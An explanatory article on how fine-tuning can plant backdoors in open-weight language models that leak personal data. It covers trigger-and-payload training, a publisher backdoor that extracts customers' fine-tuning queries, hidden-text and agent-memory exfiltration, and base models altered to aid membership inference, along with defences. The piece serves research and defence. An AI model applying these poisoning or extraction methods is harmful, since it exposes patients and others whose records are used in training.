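# Backdoors planted by fine-tuning in open-weight models to leak personal information, and who is accountable

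## Backdoors in downloadable models and the people who handle them

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the output resembles the training examples. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A clinic can run such a model on its own computer without sending any text to a technology company, which appeals to people who handle confidential records.

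The same freedom lets anyone alter a model and pass the altered copy on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a single modification can reach many users this way, though it is mostly concerned with the removal of safety features. Someone can also train a backdoor into a model, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen condition occurs. When that behaviour leaks personal information, the people it harms usually had no say in the choice of model, and several organisations may have handled the model before it reached those people's data.

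### Fine-tuning and adapters

Most people who change a model do it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) say this dataset usually has a few hundred to several thousand examples. They also note that fine-tuning data, such as medical records and legal documents, tend to be more sensitive than the web text used to train the original model, and that the people who fine-tune on such data often start with a model someone else made.

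Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A cheaper method, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, an adapter. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give the arithmetic for one weight matrix W of the model:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an r of 10, training adjusts 20,000 numbers instead of a million. People can share the adapter as a small separate file, and whoever downloads it adds it to their own copy of the base model. An adapter can carry a backdoor just as well as a full set of weights can.

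### How training plants a hidden behaviour

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in such questions, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think it is Quito." Most of the training examples give the right answer regardless of the guess. In 12.5% of the examples, Khilar put a short, odd phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the model answers "Lima" when the phrase is absent and "Quito" when it is present.

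The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The agreement with a wrong guess is the payload, which is what the model does once the backdoor is active. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload occurs, and in Khilar's working backdoors it was close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly, and it stayed at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. An attacker needs a high attack success rate, but also high clean accuracy, because an owner would notice if the model became much less accurate.

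Researchers call an ordinary training set that someone has augmented with attacker-made examples a poisoned dataset. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a sum. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, $L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$ for its average loss on ordinary prompts with their proper answers, and $L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$ for its average loss on triggered prompts with the attacker's answers. The attacker looks for the parameters θ* that make the weighted sum smallest:

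$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \big[L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)\big]$$

A loss is a number that grows as the model gives the desired answer a lower probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and one of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The factor λ sets how heavily the triggered examples count.

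A single model can do well on both terms, although the first rewards honesty and the second rewards flattery, because the trigger phrase makes the prompts different. The terms would conflict only if the same prompt required two different answers. A model that always gives the right capital has a low first term but a high second one, and a model that always agrees with the user has the reverse. A model that agrees only when the phrase is present scores low on both. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total, which pushes the model towards this behaviour. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters has ample capacity to learn the extra condition.

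The weight on the triggered examples can be very small. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, pool the clean and poisoned sets and minimise the loss over the union, so the relative size of the two sets determines the weight instead of a separate λ. They used 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.01, and the model still learned the backdoor. A plausible reason is that ordinary examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them has little effect on how the model responds to it. Adding more poisoned examples does help the attacker. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), where the backdoor made the model give a biased recommendation, attack success on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 61% with 10 poisoned examples to about 96% with 200. The model's usefulness score on clean prompts barely changed,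 from 7.10 to 7.18.

The clean examples also teach the model when not to produce the payload. One of the test backdoors in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) is meant to produce its payload only for coding requests that contain the trigger. The training data therefore also include coding requests without the trigger and other requests with it, all with ordinary answers. Since neither a coding request nor the trigger predicts the payload by itself, the model learns to produce it only when both are present.

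Khilar's models are tiny by current standards and the task is artificial, but the effect also occurs in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues studied backdoors in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors came from fine-tuning and others from editing the weights directly.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because it measures clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the model's owner has no realistic chance of guessing it. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about six billion billion sequences of four tokens. A trigger can also be a writing style, a topic, or the presence of a particular tool. Experimenters supply the trigger themselves, so an attack success rate doesn't measure how often the trigger would come up in ordinary use. A backdoor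 that works half the time on a topic that comes up every day could do a great deal of damage, while one that works every time on a phrase nobody types will leak nothing until the attacker finds a way to get the phrase into the model's input.

### Which personal data can leak

In the capital-cities example, the payload is a wrong answer. When the payload discloses personal information, it matters which of three places the model gets the information from.

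The personal information that a backdoor leaks may be in the records someone later uses to fine-tune the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, show that the publisher of a base model can prepare it so that, after a customer fine-tunes it on private data, the publisher can recover part of those data just by querying the customer's finished model. This puts the people whose records were used for fine-tuning at risk, even if the finished model is never given another document about them.

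The personal information may be in the context, meaning everything the model reads when it answers, such as a letter it has to summarise. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to conceal pieces of that text inside ordinary-looking output, where an outsider who knows the scheme can read them. In their threat model, the attacker shares the fine-tuned model publicly as a helpful tool for tasks such as writing summaries. Meier and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors because it has no trigger and the model conceals text during normal use. Calling it a backdoor therefore stretches the definition, but the difference is slight for the person whose letter leaks, since somebody still trained a hidden behaviour into a model and then offered it as something else.

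The leaked information may also come from an agent's memory. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as search or a command line, and many agents also store what users have told them in earlier sessions. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoored agent that, when triggered, looks up this stored information and sends it out disguised as a routine search. *SilentCall* (2026), which also deals with hidden tool use in open-weight agents, reports that the attack needs only ordinary fine-tuning.

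The three also differ in timing. A clinic that never fine-tunes a model has no training records to leak, but every letter it gives the model enters the context. Memory is worse in one respect because it accumulates, so one activation of the backdoor can expose months of conversation.

### What a backdoor is not

Several other problems get similar headlines but need different remedies. One is malicious code inside a model file, which runs when somebody loads the file. A backdoor of the kind described here consists only of unusual values among billions of numbers, so a virus scanner has no code to detect. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that poisoned weights need new methods.

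In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model reads, such as a web page or a document, and even a model with no backdoor follows it as though it came from the user. The defense is to remove or filter the text. A backdoor is in the model's weights and is present in every copy of them, so the owner has to repair or replace the model. An attacker can use both, for example by placing a backdoor's trigger in a document that the victim's model will read.

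Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from accidental memorisation. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training data even when no attacker has prepared them to do so. Vassilev and colleagues write that a model given the opening words of a text about a person may complete it with that person's email address, phone number or location. A related test, membership inference, is meant only to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can be damaging if the data came from, say, an HIV clinic. Du and colleagues describe base models that attackers have prepared so that both kinds of leak become more likely after fine-tuning. From the outside, such a leak can look accidental, even though someone deliberately prepared the model for it.

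The standard way to limit what a model reveals about any one training record is differential privacy, which NIST (2025) describes as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

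$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. Trainers cap the influence of each example on the parameters and add random noise at every step, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains. A smaller ε means more protection but also more noise, which can make the model less accurate. This can be a serious problem in medicine. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopaedia articles on recent AI topics, and the share of accurate claims fell from 37.7% without differential privacy to 31.6% at an ε of 8. Even that setting is not strict, since $e^{8}$ is about 3,000. The guarantee also covers only training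 records, not a letter in the context or a note in an agent's memory.

### A clinic and its letters

Suppose a company, the publisher, trains a base model and releases its weights. A second firm, the fine-tuner, trains that model to summarise medical letters, using example letters and their summaries. It uploads the result to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download. A clinic, the deployer, downloads the summariser and runs it on its own machines to summarise its patients' letters, which contain names, dates of birth, diagnoses and prescriptions. The clinic sends some of the summaries to other doctors and to insurers. Later, it emerges that the model has been leaking patients' details.

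The clinic could have done little to check the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model typically cannot inspect its training data or compare its weights with the original model's, and can only try inputs and observe the outputs. This is plainly right about the training data. The obstacle to comparing weights is more a lack of skill and time than of access, since the clinic has the summariser's weights on its own disk and could download the base model too, provided the fine-tuner had named it. A specialist could make the comparison, but few clinics employ one.

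Who planted the backdoor? There are three possibilities, and the law may treat them very differently.

In the publisher variant, the backdoor was in the base model from the start. The fine-tuner trained that model further in good faith, and the backdoor survived, as some backdoors do. The publisher may never have heard of the clinic or sought patients' letters in particular, since a base model goes to thousands of fine-tuners and any of them might hold valuable data.

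In the fine-tuner variant, the base model was clean and the fine-tuner added the backdoor while making the summariser. Meier and colleagues describe this scenario, with a useful tool as the bait. The fine-tuner chose the task, wrote the description on the hub and knew what sort of data would pass through the model.

In the poisoned-data variant, the publisher and the fine-tuner are both honest, but a third party slipped triggered examples into the letters the fine-tuner got from an outside supplier. Vassilev and colleagues call this data poisoning because the attacker controls part of the training data. They use the term model poisoning only when the attacker controls the model itself, as in the other two variants. How realistic this variant is depends on the payload. The experiments with a few hundred poisoned examples concern simple behaviours, such as a biased recommendation. Meier and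 colleagues used hundreds of thousands of examples to teach their concealment. A fine-tuner who had ordered a few thousand letters would presumably notice that many extra, but a cruder leak would need fewer.

Iwahana and colleagues distinguish the defender who trains a model on data from third parties from the defender who receives a finished model. The clinic is always the second kind, but in the poisoned-data variant the fine-tuner is both. The fine-tuner and the supplier had the poisoned examples and could have read them, whereas the publisher, the hub and the clinic never saw them.

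Someone investigating the leak may be unable to tell from the model alone whether the fine-tuner wrote the poisoned letters or bought them without knowing they were poisoned. The same examples and training process could produce identical weights in both cases. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the supplier's original delivery, the fine-tuner's copy of the training data or the correspondence between the two firms.

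## A base model that reveals the data it is later fine-tuned on

A publisher who plants a backdoor in a base model has not seen the records that customers will later fine-tune it on, so a fixed payload, like the wrong answers about capital cities, cannot disclose them. To steal a customer's data, the payload has to depend on what the model learns after its release. Zhang and colleagues built such a backdoor by training base models to repeat user queries from the training data when given a secret instruction. After they fine-tuned the models again on data that stood in for a customer's private records, the same instruction made the models repeat queries from the new data.

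Each training example consists of a query, which is the input, and an answer, which is the output. If a firm trains a model to summarise medical letters, the letters are the queries and the summaries are the answers. Zhang and colleagues were more concerned with trade secrets than privacy. They point out that anyone who has a company's queries can get good answers from another strong model, so the queries are the part worth stealing. In the medical example, the queries also contain most of the patients' details.

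In this attack, the publisher needs only chat access to the fine-tuned model. Earlier attacks, including those that alter a base model to memorise more, generally relied on the attacker seeing more than the text of the replies or already having data like the customer's. For example, the method in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) uses the model's confidence scores and compares its behaviour with the base model's.

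### Why the model memorises the queries

During fine-tuning, the software presents a query and its answer as one continuous text and adjusts the weights to make each token more probable, given the tokens before it. Let x be a query of m tokens and y an answer of n tokens. If the software counts both halves, the loss for this example is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

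The second sum trains the model to answer the query, while the first trains it to predict the query itself, which is of little use to the company because its users will write their own. Even so, several popular tools, including Hugging Face's fine-tuning library TRL, used the first sum by default when Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments.

Training can lower the first sum only by making the wording of the queries more probable. After several passes over the same few thousand examples, the model can reproduce many of them word for word. This also happens in a model without a backdoor, and it is the first of the two conditions the attack depends on.

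### Why a chat message can bring them out

Chat models learn from text labelled as user turns and model turns. The memorised queries are in the user turns, but a chat interface shows only what the model generates in its own turn. Asking an ordinary fine-tuned model for its training queries therefore works badly. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, such a model outputs a made-up query on a similar topic, an answer instead of a query, or a statement that it has not seen any query of that kind.

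To plant the backdoor, the publisher starts with a collection of ordinary queries and adds examples in which the secret instruction names an opening word and the correct response is a real query that begins with it. Other examples teach the model to decline when no query begins with that word. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a shortcut that makes the model, when given the instruction, write in its own turn what it would otherwise predict for the user's turn.

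The second condition is that this shortcut survives the customer's fine-tuning. It does because the customer's examples, like other clean data, don't contain the trigger. But training on them changes the model's predictions for the user's turn, so the shortcut now leads to the changed predictions.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing two probability distributions after fine-tuning. One was for what the model would write in the user's turn after a given opening word, and the other was for what it wrote in its own turn after the extraction instruction and the same word. They measured the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions P and Q over possible outputs w is

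$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 0.61 for the model without a backdoor and 0.11 for the model with one. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 1.8 without the backdoor and 1.1 with it. These figures are for a single opening word. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with other opening words but give no numbers for them.

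To estimate the first distribution, they had the model continue the user's turn directly. A chat interface doesn't allow this, but anyone with the weights can do it. A fine-tuner who uploads a model to a hub may therefore expose memorised queries to every downloader, even if the base model had no backdoor. The backdoor makes the most difference to a company that keeps its fine-tuned model on its own servers and only lets outsiders chat with it.

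### How much came out

The experiments used Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion) as base models. Two public datasets, each cut to 5,000 examples, stood in for private data. Dolly consists of general questions and instructions, and Finance mixes general questions with financial ones. Few or none of their queries (0.00% for Dolly and 0.28% for Finance) also appeared in the publisher's training set, so the models could have learned almost none of them there. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models without a backdoor and gave them the same extraction instruction.

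Their main measure is the match ratio. Let x be the real query, r the model's output, and p the part at the beginning on which the two agree. With |·| for length in tokens,

$$\text{match ratio}=\frac{2\,|p|}{|x|+|r|}$$

Suppose the real query is "What dose of ibuprofen is safe for children" and the output is "What dose of ibuprofen is dangerous". If each word is one token, the query has 8 tokens, the output has 6, and the first 5 match, so the ratio is 10/14, or about 0.71. Words after the first difference don't count as matches. An output that gets a patient's name wrong and the diagnosis right would score poorly, while one that gets everything right except the last digit of a phone number would score almost 1. The match ratio therefore measures copied text and is only a rough guide to how much personal information has leaked.

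The table gives the results for Dolly, in percent. "Best of ten" is the highest match ratio among ten outputs for the same opening word, averaged over the opening words. Zhang and colleagues ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before the customer's fine-tuning.

| Model | Mean match, no backdoor | Mean match, backdoor | Best of ten, no backdoor | Best of ten, backdoor | MMLU, no backdoor | MMLU, backdoor |
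|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 27.4 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 81.5 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 18.7 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

The backdoor at least doubled the mean match ratio in every model and barely changed general knowledge. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, which rates the quality of replies, rose by 2 to 6 points, so a customer comparing the two versions on test scores would, if anything, choose the one with the backdoor.

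Zhang and colleagues also report that up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries came out in full in what they call practical settings. In these settings, the publisher doesn't know how the customer's queries begin, so it tries common opening words from public data and draws 2,000 outputs for each word that seems to be in use. Fifty words would take up to 100,000 outputs. The test slightly favors the attacker because Dolly itself was one of the three sources for the word list. Without it, the 30 most common words from the other two sources would still cover 63.6% of the Dolly queries.

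The other headline figure, 94.9%, is an upper bound for the largest model. It assumes that the publisher knows every opening word and how many queries begin with each, and draws 200 outputs per query. That comes to a million outputs for 5,000 queries.

In a much smaller attempt, Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries in full from 15,000 outputs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the backdoor, they recovered 5.0% in one test and 9.1% in another. Fine-tuned models therefore leak some queries even without a backdoor, but the backdoor increased the share recovered by a factor of between four and eight.

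The publisher also has to tell real queries from invented ones without a copy of the data to check against. Repetition helps, because memorised text tends to recur. A company might notice tens of thousands of nearly identical messages to its chat service, but not if the publisher can download the fine-tuned model and run it privately.

### The defences Zhang and colleagues tried

A company could probe a model by asking for its training queries in plain language. When Zhang and colleagues tried a reworded request on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the backdoored version still output 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% for the clean one. The company can easily run this test because it has the real queries to check for matches and doesn't need to search for the trigger. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a publisher who expects such probing can defeat it and keep most of the attack's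 strength.

Further training doesn't remove the backdoor. Over ten epochs (passes over the training data), the mean match ratio rose from 10.5% after the first to 62.9% after the last, because each pass strengthens the model's memory of the queries. After one or two epochs, the ratio was no higher than the 13.4% that a model without a backdoor reached after five. A company that stops early may therefore leak little of its data, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well its model would then do its job.

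Differential privacy stopped the extraction almost completely when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The mean match ratio fell from 50.9% to about 1%. But the model's accuracy on new problems also fell, from 14.0% to 1.2% at an ε of 4. Even at an ε of 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, accuracy was only 4.6%. The method also needed about one and a half times as much memory and time. Performance fell far less in Ramesh and colleagues' work on encyclopaedia articles, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the task and perhaps on how carefully the training is tuned. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) seeks a guarantee that reduces performance less.

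Training only a LoRA adapter made little difference. On the Qwen model, the mean match ratio was 30.6% with an adapter and 29.8% with full fine-tuning. On the Llama model, it was 40.0% with an adapter and 43.3% with full fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), which found LoRA models highly resistant to extraction even under loose criteria. But the attacker in that paper lets the model write freely from an empty prompt and hopes memorised text appears, whereas an attacker using the backdoor asks for the text directly. An adapter may keep memorised text from appearing unprompted but still store enough of it for a backdoored model to retrieve.

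### Leaving the queries out of the loss

The simplest remedy is to drop the first sum from the loss, so that the model still reads each query but is not trained to predict it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The mean match ratio fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, and the best of ten from 63.5% to 14.3%. Both results are well below those of the model that had no backdoor but learned to predict the queries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that extraction becomes infeasible, which seems right for their data. The company loses almost nothing by dropping the first sum, because the second sum teaches the task.

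Whether a company gets this protection by default depends on how it stores its data. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page explains that, in the current version of TRL, the default loss covers only the answers if the dataset keeps queries and answers in separate fields, but also covers the queries if the dataset consists of whole conversations or plain text. A company with a folder of chat logs would therefore have to find the right option and switch it on. For separate fields, answer-only loss was already the default in version 0.20, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

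The loss still covers the answers, which can also contain personal details. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied this with honest models and invented secrets. In their simplest experiment, a model learned to rewrite emails, and some of the rewrites ended with a four-digit code. The loss covered only the rewrites. When the original email also contained the code, the model hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions, because it could lower the loss by copying. The model had to memorise the code when it was missing from the original. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reproduced many codes that had appeared only four times, though the result depended on which other codes were in the training set.

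A summariser of medical letters is fairly safe by this reasoning, since it can normally copy the names and diagnoses from the letter. A model that learns to write full discharge letters from a doctor's brief notes would be less safe, because its training answers would contain addresses, dates of birth and past illnesses that the notes leave out. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover only queries and left answers to future work, so it's unknown how well a backdoor could retrieve answers.

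Queries may not be completely safe either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested answer-only loss against a different attack, which corresponds to the poisoned-data variant of the clinic case. The base model has not been tampered with, but an outsider adds about 100 poisoned examples to a training set of about 5,000. On mathematics problems, the attack recovered 6.48% of the other contributors' questions nearly word for word from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answer-only loss cut this to 1.70%. Without poisoning, the model still produced 1.19% under answer-only loss. It could already produce 0.51% before fine-tuning, presumably by guessing or from earlier training, and some of the remainder may come from answers that restate the question. The leak is small, but it might still matter to a company that holds thousands of sensitive records.

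### A weaker result on repetition

Furukawa and Oprea also re-ran the backdoor of Zhang and colleagues as a comparison for their own attack. They tested it on twelve combinations of four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and three datasets. The backdoor recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the queries nearly word for word. In six of the twelve combinations, it recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning leaked without a backdoor.

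That is far from 76.3%, and the number of attempts explains only part of the gap. With their standard number of outputs, roughly 20,000 for the financial questions, Furukawa and Oprea recovered 1.0% of the questions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though they did not require an exact match. Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the Dolly queries from a model of the same family and size with fewer outputs.

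The length of training probably matters more. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three epochs and Zhang and colleagues for five. In the ten-epoch run, the mean match ratio rose from 18.1% after the third epoch to 44.2% after the fifth. Furukawa and Oprea also started with models that already followed instructions, and other training details may have differed. Researchers tend to put less work into a rival's method than into their own, which could have lowered the figures too.

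Three epochs is the default in TRL, and Furukawa and Oprea found that their models had stopped improving on unseen examples by then. So a company that trains no longer than it needs to may lose a few percent of its queries to this backdoor, or no more than it would have lost without the backdoor. The 76.3% figure seems to reflect what can happen to a company that trains for longer, includes the queries in the loss and lets an attacker draw hundreds of thousands of outputs. Some companies do all of this, but the figure is not an estimate of the share of records that a typical company would lose.

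### From short questions to patients' letters

These experiments used no data from a clinic. The Finance queries average 12 tokens, according to Furukawa and Oprea, and many are questions that thousands of people might ask in the same words. Unmodified base models already produced text resembling them. If a publisher recovers a general question about interest rates, a company may lose something of value, but no individual is exposed.

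Medical letters are longer, and an exact copy requires every token to be right. If each token had an independent 95% chance of being correct, a 12-token question would be copied exactly about 54% of the time and a 300-token letter about twice in ten million attempts. The real odds are better for long texts because errors aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues found that outputs usually diverge from the real query near the beginning, so one that starts correctly has a good chance of continuing correctly. Furukawa and Oprea's attack recovered some programming problems almost word for word from a dataset whose questions average 170 tokens. A publisher also doesn't need an exact copy of a letter to learn that a named person has a particular disease.

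Phone numbers and other identifiers may be the hardest details to recover, since nothing in the surrounding text makes one digit more likely than another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, planted invented phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers in training data that included patients' questions to doctors. The backdoor of Zhang and colleagues recovered none of them. This result is not conclusive, because Li and colleagues put the secrets only in the queries and don't say whether the training loss included the queries. If it didn't, the backdoor would have had little to retrieve. They also designed their measure of success for their own attack.

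Identifiers of this kind get into real training sets. Li and colleagues cite an inspection by South Korea's data protection authority that found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. They also cite a Canadian investigation that found sensitive information in the conversations OpenAI used for fine-tuning, despite filtering and human review.

On present evidence, the descriptive part of a record is more likely to leak than its numbers. A patient's account of a rare illness, a job and a home town follows ordinary patterns of language, so a model can reproduce it more easily than a string of digits, and it may be enough for a neighbour or an employer to recognise the person. No experiment here has measured how often a model with this backdoor would reproduce such an account. A test would need realistic letters about invented patients, with the queries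 included in the training loss, and a score based on the facts recovered about each person instead of the number of matching words.

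## Base models altered to memorise more during fine-tuning

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the publisher uses an instruction to bring out memorised queries. A publisher can also plant a backdoor that needs no instruction because the customer's own fine-tuning activates it. The publisher alters the base model so that this fine-tuning leaves clearer traces of the training records.

Three groups introduced the idea within weeks of each other in spring 2024: Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) in *PreCurious*; Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) in *Privacy Backdoors*; and Feng and Tramèr (2024) in a separate paper with the same main title. In all three, the victim downloads altered weights, fine-tunes them on private data and gives outsiders some access to the result. The first two groups mostly study membership inference, which only establishes whether a record the attacker already holds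 was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr recover the records themselves, but their attacker needs more access.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on the records it trains on. To test a record, an attacker submits it, works out the loss from the probabilities the model gives to each token, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low enough. Some texts have a low loss in any model, though. A form letter is easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on it. Careful attackers correct for this by subtracting the loss that a reference model, which never trained on the private data, gives to the same record x:

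$$L(x;\theta)-L(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})<\gamma$$

With a stricter threshold γ, the test finds fewer members (records that were in the training data) but also wrongly flags fewer non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers usually fix a low false positive rate and report the true positive rate at that level. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to a 2022 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others.

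In an experiment on personal identifiers, Wen and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 4.9% with an ordinary base model and 87.4% with an altered one, both at a false positive rate of 1%. If an attacker tests 500 members and 500 non-members at these rates, the test wrongly flags 5 non-members with either model. It correctly flags about 25 members with the ordinary model and 437 with the altered one.

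A real attacker would rarely have a list that is half members. If 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are a clinic's patients, the same test wrongly flags 99 people with either model. It correctly flags about 5 patients with the ordinary model and 87 with the altered one, so a flagged person is a patient about 5% of the time with the ordinary model and 47% with the altered one. Some researchers therefore report results at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which would mean about one false alarm among the 9,900 people who are not patients.

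### Widening the gap in loss

The attacker in Wen and colleagues' paper already has the records they want to check for in the victim's data, and shifts the base model's loss on them before releasing it. Raising the loss worked well for image models, but lowering it worked better for language models. To lower it, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of two losses, as with an ordinary backdoor: one on ordinary text to keep the model useful and one on the chosen records to make the model memorise them. If the victim's data contain one of those records, fine-tuning reinforces the memory. If not, the memory fades and the loss rises again. The attacker can then infer whether a record was in the victim's data by checking whether its loss stayed low or rose.

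The 87.4% comes from a model with 125 million parameters, and each planted record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. A patient's letter would normally appear once, which would probably make it harder to detect. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a clinical language model on hospital notes to which they had added 150 statements, each linking an invented patient to a rare disease. The true positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 2.4% to 93.3%. This experiment shows most clearly how membership inference can hurt someone, because an attacker could guess a short statement that a named person has a certain disease and then confirm it. Someone who already holds a complete medical letter has little left to learn by confirming that it was in the training data.

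For identifiers of the same kind that the attacker had not trained on, the attack's true positive rate was still 66.4%. So an attacker may not need the exact records to prepare the model, but would still need them to run the test.

Liu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has text similar to the victim's but none of the victim's records. The attacker publishes a base model prepared to overfit, which means to learn the particular examples instead of what they have in common. The method depends on how the victim decides when to stop training. If the victim makes a fixed number of passes over the data, the attacker trains the model on similar text beforehand. The model then has little left to learn about the subject in general, so it soon starts memorising details during fine-tuning. If the victim stops once the model is good enough, the attacker releases a model that is worse at the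 task, so that the victim needs more passes over each record. The attacker can also recommend fine-tuning methods in the instructions that come with the model.

With adapters on GPT-2, a small and old language model, altering the base weights raised the true positive rate at 0.01% false positives from 0.30% to 2.40% on emails from the energy company Enron, and from 0.52% to 68.33% on medical research text from PubMed. The Enron rise is eightfold but small in absolute terms. The percentages fit a test set of about 670 emails, which would make it a rise from 2 emails to 16. The PubMed rise is 131-fold and large, but full fine-tuning of an unaltered GPT-2 on the same text already gave 73.04% after twenty passes over the data. Adapters normally protect training data to some extent, and in this experiment the altered weights removed most of that protection.

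Rashid and colleagues use unlearning, a technique that normally serves to make a model forget certain data. They reason that training on slightly garbled copies of a text, along with the text itself, helps to prevent overfitting. Doing the reverse should therefore encourage it. Their attacker garbles the candidate records and trains the base model to be bad at predicting the garbled copies, but only as long as its loss on ordinary text stays below a limit τ:

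$$\max_{\theta}\ L_{\text{garbled}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)\le\tau$$

When the victim later fine-tunes this model, its loss on the original records falls further than it otherwise would, which widens the gap between members and non-members. In a test using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and personal identifiers, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 61.6%. The model also became worse at predicting the validation text, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rising from about 9 to 11. Rashid and colleagues call such changes negligible, but a customer who had fine-tuned the original model for comparison might well notice an increase of about a fifth.

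They also tried to extract text by giving each model the first fifth of each of 500 sequences containing personal identifiers. The altered model completed 32 correctly and the ordinary one 8. When each sequence appeared five times in the training data, the altered model completed 245, and with fifteen appearances it completed 430. Repetition increased extraction far more than the tampering did. A clinic's letters often repeat the same patient's address and history, so removing duplicates before fine-tuning seems worthwhile whatever the base model. Liu and colleagues found that deduplication helped, although their altered model still leaked more after heavy deduplication than an ordinary model did without any.

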